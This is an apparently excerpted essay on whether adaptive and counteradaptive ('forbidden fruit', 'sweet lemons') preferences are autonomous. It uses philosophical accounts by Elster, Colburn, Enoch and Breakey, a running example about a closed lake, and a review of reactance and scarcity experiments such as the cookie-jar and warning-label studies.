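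Vanberg points out that von Weizsäcker also defends people's freedom to choose on the ground that a choice is legitimate simply because it is theirs. This defence requires neither a single correct ranking of the flats nor adaptive preferences. On that view, Ines may stay in B and Leo may keep paying to swap.

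## Whether forbidden-fruit and sweet-lemon preferences are autonomous

If a choice is legitimate simply because a person made it, it doesn't matter how she came to want what she chose. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, the philosopher David Enoch (2020) calls having the last word "sovereignty" and distinguishes it from "non-alienation", which depends on whether a person's own values and deep commitments settle what she does. Ines keeps her sovereignty as long as nobody moves her out of flat B against her will, whether or not her fondness for the flat is really hers.

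Enoch argues that adaptive preferences leave sovereignty intact because the person still decides, and the same should be true of counteradaptive ones. Nora's brother alone decides whether he climbs the fence, but the dispute is about whether his desire for the lake is his own.

The brother is an example of forbidden fruit. In May he gave the lake 4 and the pool 5, and since the closure he has given the lake 8. For an example of sweet lemons, suppose Nora still gives the lake 7, but her score for the pool has risen from 5 to 8. Her preference has adapted because she now ranks the pool above the lake and would choose it even if the lake were open. Choosing the pool over an evening at home would not show this. Enoch describes a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer, and who finds that she lacks the talent to compose. If she chooses philosophy over law,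 her preferences haven't adapted, because she always preferred philosophy to law. They adapt only if she comes to rank philosophy above composing.

Philosophers devised most of their tests of autonomy with the fox or oppressed people in mind. The conclusions about Nora and her brother are therefore inferences from those tests, unless they are attributed to a named philosopher.

### Causes outside the person

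By Elster's standard, the fox and the brother both lack autonomy, because something outside them changed what they want. Nora lacks it too, unless she planned the change herself.

Ben Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects that Elster can't explain this verdict. Elster treats autonomy as a "mere residual", whatever is left after removing the desires produced by a short list of bad mechanisms. But nobody can tell which mechanisms belong on the list without already knowing what autonomy is, so the definition is circular. Pointing out that the mechanisms work unconsciously doesn't solve the problem. People don't usually plan to be hungry or sleepy either, and Colburn thinks only a very austere view of autonomy would imply that eating and going to bed are not autonomous.

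### Endorsing a want, or its history

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires. On the account of autonomy that grew out of his work, a want is a person's own if she endorses having it. Gerald Dworkin described autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's preferences and to accept them or try to change them. The brother's want fails the endorsement test if he wishes he could forget the lake, but passes if he is glad that he wants it. Nora's want almost certainly passes, because few people mind being content.

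The fox may also pass the endorsement test. Enoch notes that the fox can wish to be rid of his desire for the grapes while he still has it, in which case losing the desire restores harmony. People more readily endorse a want that makes life comfortable than one that leaves them frustrated. The test will therefore tend to favour sour grapes and sweet lemons over forbidden fruit, for reasons that have little to do with whether the wants are a person's own.

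Colburn discusses an objection from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, who imagined a woman brought up to want to obey her husband. The woman strongly wants not to wash the dishes, and wishes just as strongly that she had no such disobedient desires. On Dworkin's account her reluctance should give way to that wish, but Friedman thinks the reluctance may be more autonomous. Colburn adds that the wish to be obedient could itself be an adaptive preference, if the woman's society leaves few options to anyone who is independent. The same could be true of pride in disobedience, since the brother may admire his stubbornness only because he spent eight years at a strict school.

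On John Christman's 1991 account, as Enoch summarizes it, a preference is autonomous if the person would have endorsed the way it came about, had she reflected on it. The brother might be glad to want the lake but still dislike learning that a fence made him want it. Nora might not mind how her preference formed, since getting used to things is how most people manage. Much depends on how people like to see themselves. Someone who prides himself on his taste would be embarrassed to learn that a fence had shaped it, while someone who prides himself on his independence might be pleased.

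Enoch doesn't think any test of this kind can be enough. His main example is a woman in a highly conservative society who goes hungry so that her husband can eat more than he needs. He supposes that she approves of this preference at every level and has no rebellious desires. She is autonomous on Frankfurt's account, and Enoch thinks Christman would have to call her autonomous too. To Enoch, her lack of inner conflict makes her seem less autonomous.

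### One lake and lakes in general

In *Sour grapes and character planning*, Luc Bovens (1992) argues that character planning leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences but sour grapes does not. As Colburn reports the argument, the fox changes how he ranks a particular thing without reasoning about things of that kind. Someone who plans her character can also revise the reasons behind the ranking.

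Nora has always preferred open water to swimming in lanes. If she now ranks the pool above the lake but would still pick any other lake over any other pool, her new ranking doesn't fit her own reasons. If she has come to care more about company and regular exercise, and would choose a pool in other towns too, her preferences are coherent.

The brother's preferences are incoherent because he gives this lake 8 but would give an identical lake without a fence 4. He could make them coherent by saying that he likes forbidden places as such, but then he should also want to climb into the waterworks.

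Colburn sets Bovens's proposal aside, adopting David Zimmerman's objection that it focuses on the content of preferences and so misses some variants of the fox's mechanism. A fox who came to despise everything that grows above his head would have consistent preferences, but he would hardly be more autonomous as a result.

### Influences that have to stay hidden

Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. A person decides for herself if she meets two conditions. The first is endorsement, which means that she would judge the thing valuable if she reflected on it, whether or not she actually reflects. Colburn's example is someone with a talent for both genetics and the piano who goes into cancer research without weighing one against the other, but who could have explained the choice if asked. The second is independence, which means that her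 reflection is free of influences that would make the decision less her own.

To say which influences those are, Colburn proposes a test for what he calls covert influence. One can apply it in three steps:

1. Note what the person takes to be the reason for her preference.
2. Find out what actually explains it.
3. Ask whether that would still be the explanation if she knew about it.

If a person's preference would not survive her learning what explains it, the influence is covert and the preference lacks independence. The explanation must be one that works only as long as she doesn't know it, not one she has merely forgotten.

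Colburn borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp in which a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. People in the audience come to want ice cream and think they want it because it is nice. If they learned about the advertisements, they could still want it. They might find another reason for wanting it, or they might disown the desire and see it as an unwanted craving. Either way, the advertisements would no longer explain a sincerely held preference.

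The fox is in the same position. He can't go on disliking the grapes for being sour once he knows that he believes they are sour only because he can't reach them. Here is how the test applies to both of these cases and to two versions each of Nora and her brother:

| | What the person thinks | What explains the preference | Would it still, once known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema-goer | Ice cream is nice | Hidden advertisements | No |
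| Fox | The grapes are sour | He can't reach them | No |
| Brother, first version | No other water is as good | The fence | No |
| Brother, second version | They closed it, and I won't have them tell me where to swim | The fence, and his dislike of orders | Yes |
| Nora, first version | The pool is lovely | She has nowhere else to swim | No |
| Nora, second version | I may as well enjoy what I have | Her decision to make the best of it | Yes |

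Colburn gives the first two verdicts, and the others are inferences. They imply that some forbidden-fruit preferences are autonomous and others are not. In the first version, the brother has a belief about the water, and once he learns that his only ground for it is the fence, he is in no better position than the fox. In the second version, he already knows about the fence, so he has nothing to discover. Sweet-lemon preferences divide in the same way.

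Someone who says "I want it because you banned it" may be reporting a cause or giving a reason, so the statement doesn't quite settle whether the preference is autonomous. A man may notice, with some irritation, that bans make him want things. He then knows the cause of his desire but hasn't said why what he wants is worth wanting. He passes the test for covert influence but may fail Colburn's other condition, endorsement. Colburn also leaves open whether the absence of covert influence is enough for independence.

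Donald Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, suspects that Colburn's treatment of the ice cream relies on an ambiguity between the causes of a preference and its justification. Bruckner also distinguishes what first produced a preference from what sustains it. The brother might have first gone to the lake because of the fence, then discovered that he likes cold water. The cold would then explain why he still goes, even if he never learned what first drew him there.

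Bruckner concludes that Colburn hasn't shown anything wrong with preferences formed by covert influences. His case is good where a preference has since found better support, but weaker where it hasn't. As long as the brother's preference depends entirely on the fence and he attributes it to the water, he is wrong about his own reasons, which is some ground for doubting that he has decided for himself.

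Bruckner and Colburn may disagree less than they seem to. Bruckner's notes suggest that Colburn is sympathetic to adding a repudiation condition, presumably that a covert influence undermines a preference's autonomy only if the person would disown the preference on learning of the influence. Bruckner writes that he would now ask people to reflect on how a preference came about as well as on what it is for. If both make these changes, both will have to consider what the brother thinks of his preference once he knows about the fence.

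### Whether raising is better than lowering

Elster observed that the fox's mechanism usually lowers the option that is out of reach, while character planning usually raises the one within reach. Colburn thinks it would be uharitable to read this as Elster's definition of the difference, though some later writers have treated it as one. Sweet lemons resemble character planning in this respect, since Nora has raised her opinion of something she can have.

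Some of the credit is deserved, because experience can check an opinion about something a person has in a way that it can't check one about something she lacks. A raised opinion is therefore more likely to contain some learning. Nora swims in the pool several times a week, so if she has talked herself into thinking it quiet, she will find out otherwise at the next school party, whereas the fox never gets to taste a grape. Nora also still gives the lake 7, so she will give an honest answer to a friend who asks whether it is worth visiting if it reopens.

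But the direction of a preference change doesn't show whether the person brought it about deliberately. A swimmer who can't bear to feel cheated, and would deny this if anyone suggested it, could raise their rating of the pool from 5 to 8 just as easily as one who set out to like it.

Sweet lemons may be more worrying than sour grapes in one respect. Hugh Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010) describes people who scorn what they can't have and habitually think only about its defects. He argues that they still want it and readily admit this if it suddenly becomes available. A prisoner who has learned to despise the outside world may therefore change his mind when he is offered release, but one who has come to love his cell may not want to leave.

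### Defiance and freedom

Suppose the council needs the pool for school lessons and has noticed that Nora's brother prefers to swim wherever is fenced off. It can get him out of the pool by fencing the lake, because he will climb the fence to swim there. A person who always does the opposite of what he is told is as easy to control as an obedient one, because whoever gives the orders only has to reverse them. If the brother found out about the plan, he could go back to the pool to spite the council. But once the council guessed that he knew, it would still be deciding where he swims.

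This is a good argument against automatic defiance. It doesn't apply to someone who resists orders because she values her freedom, and whose resistance depends on what the orders are. She would accept a fence round a lake full of toxic algae but object to one that the council couldn't justify. If she learned of the plan about the school lessons, she would object at the next council meeting, but she would have no new reason to prefer either the lake or the pool. Her objections depend on what the council does, as a juror's verdict depends on the evidence, and nobody would say that this dependence takes away the juror's autonomy.

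The brother could also value defiance for its own sake. Elster allows for something similar. He would welcome a proof that anti-conformism, the desire to be unlike other people, is incompatible with autonomy, but he doesn't have one. If the brother has thought about it and wants to be a man who breaks rules, he hides nothing from himself, and his preference passes Colburn's test. His policy still lets the council steer him, which may be foolish, but he can adopt a foolish policy autonomously.

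Much of the confusion about forbidden fruit comes from failing to distinguish wanting the option from wanting not to be subject to someone else's will. These wants call for different remedies. If the brother wants to swim in the lake, an identical lake a mile away should do just as well. A second lake won't help if he objects to the council deciding for him, but he might accept the closure if the swimmers had voted for it themselves. If a drought had emptied the lake, a keen swimmer would be as badly off as he was with the fence, but someone who objected only to the council's control would have no complaint.

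Nora's neighbour, who signed the petition, knows that he has only the second want. Reactance resembles his want more than it resembles a wish for cold water.

People don't always keep the two wants apart. The brother's resentment may make the water look better to him, and he may then sincerely say that he is after the water. His objection to the council could be entirely his own while his opinion of the water is only a side effect of that objection. Only the objection would then pass Colburn's test. The reply that defiance expresses a love of freedom may therefore be true of him without showing that he has decided for himself that the lake is worth an 8.

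### The case for adapting

Breakey thinks critics of adaptive preferences have conflated several different changes, and he defends one of them, which he calls Hellenistic adaptation. The name comes from the Stoics and Epicureans, who taught that happiness depends closely on having desires one can satisfy. In Hellenistic adaptation, a person stops wanting something, and doesn't merely stop pursuing it, because wanting it with little chance of getting it was making her unhappy. The fox in the sour-grapes fable goes further and decides that nobody would want the grapes. On Breakey's account, the person adjusts her preferences to reality as she understands it, while the fox changes his beliefs about the world to suit what he prefers.

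Breakey counts the change as Hellenistic whether it is deliberate or largely unconscious, whereas Elster treats only deliberately planned change as autonomous. Breakey points to the many cases in between, in which people tell themselves to grow up, burn their old photographs, or force themselves out of the house. They are shaping their own ends, though less systematically than a Stoic would.

An unconscious change of this kind needn't involve covert influence either. A person can learn that she stopped wanting something because wanting it made her miserable, and accept that explanation. Colburn holds that adaptive preference formation is always covert, but Bruckner reports a referee's observation that people can also change their preferences in light of their options without covert influence. The two claims conflict only if every such change counts as "adaptive".

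Breakey also uses Bruckner's earlier test, under which an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection. He expects most people to endorse a change that served their happiness, since most people count happiness among their goals. He makes an exception for mistaken adaptation. His example, from the Stoic Epictetus, is young women who devote themselves to pleasing men because they know of no other way to be happy and don't realize how briefly this one will last. They would presumably not endorse the change if they knew more.

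Sweet lemons fit this defence fairly well. Breakey's examples include the advice to love the one you're with. Nora can use the defence as long as she says only that liking the pool makes her happier. If she insists that pools are better than lakes for everybody, she has moved from a sensible view about her own wants to an unsupported one about the world, which is what Breakey criticises the fox for doing.

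This gives almost no support to forbidden-fruit preferences. Enoch helps explain why, using Derek Parfit's distinction between reasons that concern the thing one wants and reasons that concern the state of wanting it. If someone offered a fortune to anybody who believed that the number of stars was even, the money would be a reason to have the belief, but not evidence that it was true. Similarly, the fox has a reason to dislike the grapes because disliking them makes his life easier, but that reason doesn't concern the grapes themselves. Enoch thinks this makes many adaptive preferences irrational in one respect, but he denies that it makes them less autonomous.

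The brother usually lacks even a reason of that sort. He learns nothing about the lake by rating it 8, and doing so makes his July worse. He would have such a reason if wanting the lake kept him going to council meetings until the council gave in. Otherwise his preference looks less rational than the fox's, but by Enoch's reasoning it could still be just as much his own.

Breakey's last argument concerns control. Epictetus taught that whoever can give or withhold what a person wants is that person's master, and that anyone who wishes for what depends on others "must necessarily be a slave." By that standard, the council had little power over the brother in May and has a good deal in July. Not wishing for what depends on others is shrewd advice for people who can't do anything about a limit. But whether the council treats its swimmers with respect also depends on the council, so Epictetus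 would have them stop wishing for that too. The lake would stay closed even if everyone in town followed his advice and became free in his sense.

Even a preference with a bad history can deserve respect. Breakey imagines Amy, whose parents hoped to make a fortune from her tennis and forced her to practise throughout her childhood. She still loves the game as an adult, and stopping her from playing would harm her. Breakey also argues that adapted preferences give a person good reason to grant or withhold consent about her own life, but are poor grounds for deciding what opportunities other people should have. When Nora tells the council in September that she is happy at the pool, the council has a good reason not to make her leave, but her preference does not justify keeping everyone else out of the lake.

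### When the limit is an injustice

Enoch thinks that, in an important class of cases, a preference is less than autonomous because unjust conditions, which violate the person's own rights, shaped it in the appropriate way. He explains the case of the woman who goes hungry this way. A social order that routinely wrongs her has shaped what she wants, and when she acts on that preference she is more like a pawn in someone else's game than the author of her life.

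Enoch's account is more favorable to the fox than Elster's or Colburn's. A vine that grows too high doesn't wrong the fox, so Enoch doesn't count the fox's new preference as lacking autonomy on this ground, though it is still a response to the wrong kind of reason. He adds that it would be different if the fox had been about to get grapes that were rightfully his, and Aesop had taken them away because he needed the story.

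Enoch admits that much depends on the words "in the appropriate way." He imagines that someone kidnaps him and keeps him for years in a room that contains little besides a piano. He comes to love playing and continues after his release. The kidnapping was a grave injustice and led to the preference, but Enoch doesn't think it makes the preference less autonomous, because the injustice was incidental to it. He would presumably have come to like the piano in the same way if a snowstorm had shut him in. This is close to a case of sweet lemons, and it suggests that sweet-lemon preferences can be autonomous even when the constraint that produced them is gravely unjust.

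For Nora, then, it matters why the council closed the lake. If it did so because of the algae, she has suffered no injustice, and her liking for the pool has no defect of this kind. Suppose instead that the council closed the lake to give a councillor's friend private fishing, though the townspeople have a right to use it. Nora may have come to like the pool simply by swimming there, as the captive came to like the piano, or because liking it hurts less than thinking about what the council did. In the second case, her preference changed in response to the wrong itself, much like the robbed fox's.

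The brother is a harder case. Suppose he would have accepted a closure due to algae and wants the lake only because of the fishing deal. His want then depends as directly as possible on the injustice, so Enoch's criterion seems to count it as less than autonomous. This is odd, because he is the only swimmer the council hasn't managed to subdue, and "pawn" is a strange word for someone who is obstructing its plans.

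The distinction between the two wants helps here. In his anger, the brother treats the injustice as a reason, and it is a good one, but the injustice merely caused his inflated opinion of the water. Enoch also allows that a person can make such a preference her own. Perhaps she has to understand what was wrong with its origin and endorse it anyway, from motives free of the same defect. He also treats autonomy as a matter of degree. A preference is less autonomous the graver the injustice was and the more it shaped the preference, so a small-town fishing deal may not reduce autonomy very much.

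Nobody is entitled to overrule a person's preference just because it has been found not to be autonomous. Enoch insists that judging a preference non-autonomous doesn't insult the person who holds it, and that discounting her preference can amount to an attack on her sovereignty.

### Facts that would change the verdicts

Whether the brother has decided for himself depends partly on what he knows about his own desire, and asking him is an unreliable way to find out. He may give the water as his reason because it sounds better than spite. Telling him about the fence's effect and then asking again would be a better test, though still a rough one. If his score falls, he may have seen through a covert influence, or he may just be embarrassed. If it stays at 8, he may have known all along, or he may have found a new reason on the spot, as Crisp's cinema-goers can.

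Their preferences after the council removes the fence also help show whether they were autonomous. If the brother's score drops straight back to 4, the ban was probably keeping it up. But he may have been fooled about the water, or he may have cared about the freedom, which he now has. To tell which, someone would need to have asked him in July what he thought of the water itself. If Nora keeps swimming in the pool after the lake reopens, her preference has lasted beyond the need for it, as the captive's did. That suggests it is autonomous, though not conclusively, since a preference can also last because the limit shaped the person so thoroughly. Enoch's hungry woman, for example, might well go on eating less in a house with plenty of food.

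People's reactions to a limit presumably depend on who they think imposed it and why, whereas Enoch's verdict depends on whether it was in fact unjust. If the council made up the algae, Nora would not suspect that anyone had wronged her. She could accept the closure without resentment and grow fond of the pool for what seemed to her good reasons, though she would be content partly because of a lie.

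## Experiments on forbidden and removed options

The arguments about Nora's brother assume that fencing off a lake can raise someone's opinion of it. The psychologist Jack Brehm explained how this might happen in *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966). According to Steindl, Jonas and colleagues in *Understanding Psychological Reactance* (2015), he opened the book by asking, among other things, why propaganda often fails and why the grass in the next field sometimes looks greener.

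### What Brehm's theory predicts

Reactance depends on believing that one had a freedom. Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues explain in *Don't Tread on Me* (2026) that to believe this, a person must know about the behaviour and feel capable of it, though she need not have tried it. Unlike a man who can't swim, Nora's brother lost a freedom when the lake was fenced off, because he knew he could swim there whenever he liked, even though he preferred the pool.

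Something must then threaten the freedom or remove it. A threat can be as mild as advice. Even a favour can be a threat, since the person who receives it may feel pressed to return it. Steindl and colleagues also include obstacles that arise by chance and threats that people pose to themselves when they choose one thing and so give up another.

Brehm expected reactance to be stronger when the freedom was more important, the threat was more serious, and a larger share of the person's freedoms was at stake. He also expected it to be stronger when nothing else would meet the same need, so the closure should bother swimmers more in a town without a pool.

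The evidence for these predictions is uneven. Experiments show that more severe threats arouse more reactance. But for the prediction about the share of freedoms, Rosenberg and colleagues cite one study from 1970 that supports it, one from 1975 that does not, and little since. They add that researchers have not yet studied the role of alternatives extensively.

A small threat can also imply larger ones. If the council can close the lake without asking anybody, it might close the park next. Sensenig and Brehm (1968), in *Attitude Change from an Implied Threat*, argued that such implications should increase reactance. Eyres (1974), in *The Effect of Implied Threats to Behavioural Freedoms*, ran two experiments with their method, and his main analysis did not support their argument.

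Reactance might lead the brother to climb the fence, cheer on friends who climb it, or write rude letters to the council. It might also make him like the lake more or the pool less. If nothing he does gets the lake back, he may eventually give up and feel helpless. Only the changes in how much he likes the lake and the pool are counteradaptive preferences, so the most relevant experiments here are those that measured how attractive people found an option.

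Brehm regarded reactance as a hypothetical state that nobody could measure directly. Early researchers therefore inferred it from its supposed effects, including a rise in an option's attractiveness. That makes it hard to use the same rise as evidence that reactance was the cause. People may be curious about what they can't have, pay more attention to it, or infer that anything scarce or restricted must be good. To support Brehm, an experiment has to produce a rise that these explanations would not predict.

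### A missing record and a high barrier

In *The attractiveness of an eliminated choice alternative*, Brehm, Stires and colleagues (1966) tested how removing an option affects its appeal. Students listened to four records, rated them, and learned that they would get one as a gift. Some expected to choose it themselves, and others expected the experimenter to choose for them. When they came back, the experimenter told some students in each group that the record they had ranked third had not arrived with the shipment. The students then rated the records again. The missing record became more appealing to students who had expected to choose, but not to those who had never had a choice.

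A shipping error is no sign that the music is good, so the students are unlikely to have raised their ratings because they inferred quality. They had already heard the record, so they had little reason to be curious about it. Both groups heard the same announcement, so if attention alone had raised the ratings, it should have raised them in both. Few students would have picked their third choice anyway, so they were not just disappointed at losing a favourite.

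Frustration is harder to exclude, because losing an option is presumably more annoying to someone who expected to choose. *The Allure of the Forbidden*, published in *Psychological Science*, describes two experiments in which some participants had a chance to cheat or steal and others were given that chance but then lost it. Those who lost it were the most attracted to violent video games. A violent game doesn't restore the chance to steal, so these participants came to want something other than what they had lost. For the record experiment, it would be useful to know whether the students' frustration made only the missing record more attractive.

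*When reactance effects persist despite restoration of freedom* reports a later German experiment with a similar set-up, in which 96 pupils aged 15 to 17 could pick one of four records as a present until two became unavailable. As the title indicates, restoring the freedom does not always end the effects. The brother might therefore keep overrating the lake for a while after the council takes down the fence. If so, a preference that outlasts a ban is weaker evidence that the person has found a good reason for it.

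The effect also depends on who removes the option. Steindl and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Graupmann and colleagues in which people with an individualistic outlook raised their rating of an eliminated option more when their own group had eliminated it, while people with a collectivistic outlook raised theirs more when outsiders had. This pattern makes sense if people are responding to a threat, since individualists value being distinct from their group and collectivists value belonging to it. Attention and curiosity don't readily explain it.

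An option can also become more attractive when someone else loses it. In an experiment by Andreoli and colleagues (1974), women who watched a group exclude an actor from a decision rated the topics under discussion as more attractive than did women who had seen no exclusion. The women's own options had not changed, so Elster's account of counteradaptive preferences does not cover this result.

Sharon Brehm and Marsha Weinraub (1977) looked for reactance in two-year-olds. Each child entered a room with two attractive toys, one of them behind a transparent barrier. Some barriers were low enough to reach over, while others were so high that the child had to walk round. Boys who faced a high barrier tended to go to the toy behind it first, but boys who faced a low one showed no such preference. Girls did not favour the toy behind the high barrier.

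It is safe to assume that the boys did not reason that a toy behind a screen must be expensive. But they may have gone to it because walking round a high barrier is interesting, and the researchers measured which toy the children went to, not how much they liked it. Reactance theory also does not obviously explain why only boys responded. This experiment is therefore weaker evidence of forbidden fruit than the one with the missing record.

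### Two cookies or ten

The best-known experiment on scarcity involved a jar of chocolate chip cookies. Worchel, Lee and Adewole (1975), in *Effects of Supply and Demand on Ratings of Object Value*, recruited 146 female students and used data from 134. Each woman sat at a table with a jar of either two cookies or ten. A second experimenter then came in. In some conditions he swapped his jar for hers, so that ten cookies became two or two became ten. He explained either that his participants had eaten more or fewer cookies than he expected, or that he had taken the wrong jar. In the other conditions he only checked the supply and left. The woman then ate a cookie and rated it.

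One question was whether she would like to eat more of them, on a scale from 1 (very much) to 9 (not at all). Lower numbers therefore mean a stronger desire:

| Cookies now in the jar | Swapped because of demand | Swapped because of a mistake | No swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 2.6 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Ten | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.6 |

The women wanted the cookies more when there were two than when there were ten. They wanted them more still if the number had just dropped from ten to two, and most of all if it had dropped because other people had eaten the rest. Worchel and colleagues suggest that this last difference reflects bandwagon reasoning, the inference that whatever everyone is eating must be good. Nora's cousin made the same inference about the permits.

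A swap made by mistake carries no such information. The women still wanted the cookies more after a mistaken swap than after no swap, but Worchel and colleagues tested the two kinds of swap together, so they did not test this crucial comparison separately. They also mention a simpler explanation, that two cookies may look scarcer to someone who has just seen ten.

The effects of scarcity caused by popularity or accident can be hard to separate from social concerns. Verhallen and Robben (2004), in *Scarcity and preference*, offered people recipe books that were freely available, or scarce because of popularity, limited supply or an accident. The results depended on whether what participants revealed affected other people's choices, which suggests that participants were partly responding to each other, not just to the number of books.

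Lynn (1989), in *Scarcity effects on desirability*, considered another explanation, that people want scarce things because they assume they are expensive. The cookie results are some evidence that this is not the complete explanation. Without a swap, the women liked the cookies significantly more when there were two than when there were ten, but did not think they should cost significantly more. When a swap had reduced the supply, however, their cost estimates rose along with their liking, so assumed expense may have contributed in that case.

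The women rated scarce cookies as more attractive and wanted more of them, but did not rate their taste any higher. If that is typical, a forbidden-fruit preference need not include a false belief about the thing itself. The first version of Nora's brother resembled the fox because he thought no other water was as good. The women made no comparable mistake about the cookies' taste, though they may not have known why they wanted another.

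Worchel and colleagues worried that some participants had guessed the purpose of the experiment and were trying to help. They repeated four of the conditions with 66 women who tasted the cookies, and used a long questionnaire to find out who had guessed. Among the 53 who hadn't, the pattern was much the same but weaker, and only three of the nine main comparisons were significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The 13 who had guessed showed the opposite pattern. When the researchers included them in the analysis, the effects of scarcity disappeared.

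The researchers concluded that a wish to please had not produced their original result. That is reasonable, but a finding that depends on excluding a fifth of the participants is fragile. The women had also already rated the cookies when the researchers identified which of them to exclude, and those unaffected by the shortage may have been more willing to say they had seen through it.

The 13 women are also relevant to Colburn's test of whether an influence would still explain a preference once the person knew about it. The shortage seems to have stopped influencing them once they realized its purpose. But they may just have been defying the experimenters, and the comparison is weak evidence because one of the four conditions had only one aware woman.

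### Warnings and age limits

Warning labels are closer to a prohibition than anything in the experiments with cookies and records, where nobody forbade the items. Brad Bushman and Angela Stack (1996), in *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit*, tested whether such labels attract the viewers they are supposed to deter. They gave 360 college students short descriptions of twelve invented television films, some with a warning in capital letters between asterisks. The warnings made violent films more appealing.

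Marije Nije Bijvank, Elly Konijn and colleagues (2009) found something similar with video games. They showed descriptions of six violent and six non-violent games to 310 Dutch children aged 7 to 8, 12 to 13 and 16 to 17. According to Fox News, the children found games with more restrictive age labels more attractive, especially if they had more reactant personalities. The New Republic's *Violent Video Games and the Supreme Court's Ruling* pointed out that even girls of seven and eight were drawn to mature ratings. The Washington Times (2009) reported that a symbol for violent content also made games more popular, while games with a "no violence" symbol or no label looked the most boring.

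These preferences could come from the information in the labels rather than from rebellion against the restriction. A child who enjoys violent games learns from the symbol that a game is violent and may want it for that reason, just as someone who likes hot food may pick a curry because the menu marks it as hot. An age label gives the same information less directly, because children have a fair idea of what makes a game unsuitable for them.

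Decock and Van Looy (2011), in *Forbidden or Promising Fruit*, call this the promising-fruit effect. They cite a 2006 experiment by Bushman that helps distinguish it from the forbidden-fruit effect. Bushman compared warning labels with information labels, which state what a programme contains without discouraging anyone from watching. His 900 participants, aged 9 to 77, found violent programmes more attractive with a warning than with an information label or no label.

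That comparison controls for much of what a label reveals, and probably for the attention it attracts. But people may still reason that a film must be especially violent to need a warning, and they may be curious about how violent it is. Bushman had invented the films, so none of the participants could have seen them, whereas the students in the record experiment already knew the record they couldn't have.

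Decock and Van Looy compared minors with adults. An 18+ label restricts only minors, so if adults also prefer labelled games, there must be another reason. They asked 20 minors and 21 adults to choose repeatedly between invented game covers with different labels. Minors chose labelled covers more often than unlabelled ones, but the labels had no effect on adults. The researchers took this as support for the forbidden fruit effect.

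Their own data weaken that conclusion. A violence symbol doesn't forbid anyone from playing, but it attracted minors as much as the 18+ label did, and it also had no effect on adults. Perhaps teenagers care more about violent content, or adults learn less from a label because they judge games by other signs. With 41 participants, the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

The most serious challenge to the earlier results comes from Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof (2012), in *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents*. They objected that previous experimenters had paired brief descriptions with very conspicuous labels. They showed 657 Dutch pupils the full covers of real but unfamiliar games and DVDs, with the official symbols in their normal size and place. On a ten-point scale, the pupils gave average ratings of:

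- 6.00 when the cover had no age label;
- 6.02 when the label showed that they were old enough;
- 6.01 when it showed that they were too young.

Warnings about violence, sex and bad language did not make the covers more appealing either. Pupils aged 9 to 11 liked the covers less with the warnings (6.12) than without them (6.45), so at least some of the children had noticed the symbols. The researchers repeated the analysis with pupils who scored high on both reactance and sensation seeking, and again found no effect. They calculated that their experiment had an 85 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect in an earlier meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others.

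That meta-analysis, by Bushman and Joanne Cantor (2003), found that labels make media less attractive to children under about eight, more attractive to people between about eight and about 22, and less attractive to older people. The average effect was 0.25 for males and 0.003 for females. Gosselt and colleagues list nine earlier experiments, seven of which found a forbidden-fruit effect in at least some conditions. Only one of the nine, by Peter Christenson (1992), used realistic materials, and it found that a parental advisory label made music albums less attractive to 11- to 15-year-olds.

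Realistic covers may not be the whole explanation, because Decock and Van Looy used them too. Their participants saw the same six covers repeatedly with different labels, which would have made the labels hard to ignore. In the experiment by Gosselt and colleagues, each pupil saw the same label treatment on all six test covers and so could not compare treatments. People who see one restricted option among several unrestricted ones may respond to a restriction they would otherwise overlook.

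A symbol on a laptop screen also doesn't take much away from a child. Gosselt and colleagues mention that Dutch shops generally did not enforce the age limits, so the pupils may not have felt that they were losing anything. If so, Brehm's theory would not predict reactance, and their result is evidence against the idea that labels attract children but not much evidence against the theory. Real bans and disapproving parents differ from labels because they can keep a teenager away from a game.

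### Anger at a message

Much of the recent research on reactance concerns messages instead of objects. Researchers typically compare forceful wording, such as "must" and "should", with softer wording, such as "perhaps". They then ask readers whether they felt pressured, how angry they were, and what they were thinking. Dillard and Shen (2005) proposed that anger and critical thoughts together make up reactance, which gave researchers a way to measure a state Brehm had thought unmeasurable.

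Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, combined 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. The results generally agreed with the theory but varied a good deal between studies, depending partly on the type of sample and on the participants' age and gender. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2026), in the journal *Human Communication Research*, pools 146 effect sizes from 33 studies. Its main results are correlations, which run from −1 to 1:

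| What the researchers related | Average correlation | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Forceful language and anger | .21 | 28 |
| Forceful language and negative thoughts | .17 | 25 |
| Forceful language and reactance overall | .20 | 53 |
| Gain or loss framing and reactance overall | −.02 | 12 |
| Anger and persuasion | −.23 | 42 |
| Negative thoughts and persuasion | −.18 | 39 |

Forceful language thus arouses reactance fairly reliably, but the effect is small. A correlation of .20 means the wording accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in readers' reactance. It makes almost no difference whether a message stresses what people gain by following the advice or lose by ignoring it. The last two correlations are harder to interpret, because readers who disagreed from the start may have become angry for that reason.

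None of these figures measures desire for a forbidden object. A man who reads a leaflet saying he must drink less may get angry, dismiss it and drink as much as before. Sensenig and Brehm observed in 1968 that reactance often weakens a message's influence without pushing people the other way. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment in which forceful anti-drinking messages led students to drink more than milder ones did, but the students may have drunk to defy the message rather than because beer had become more attractive.

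### Why a threat might make an option look better

Brehm's theory predicts when a threatened option will gain appeal, but it is less clear about how. In *Rebels for a Reason*, Schumpe and Leander (2025) try to explain the process with goal systems theory, which describes how people connect their goals with the means of reaching them. The more strongly a person connects a means with a goal, the more useful the means seems.

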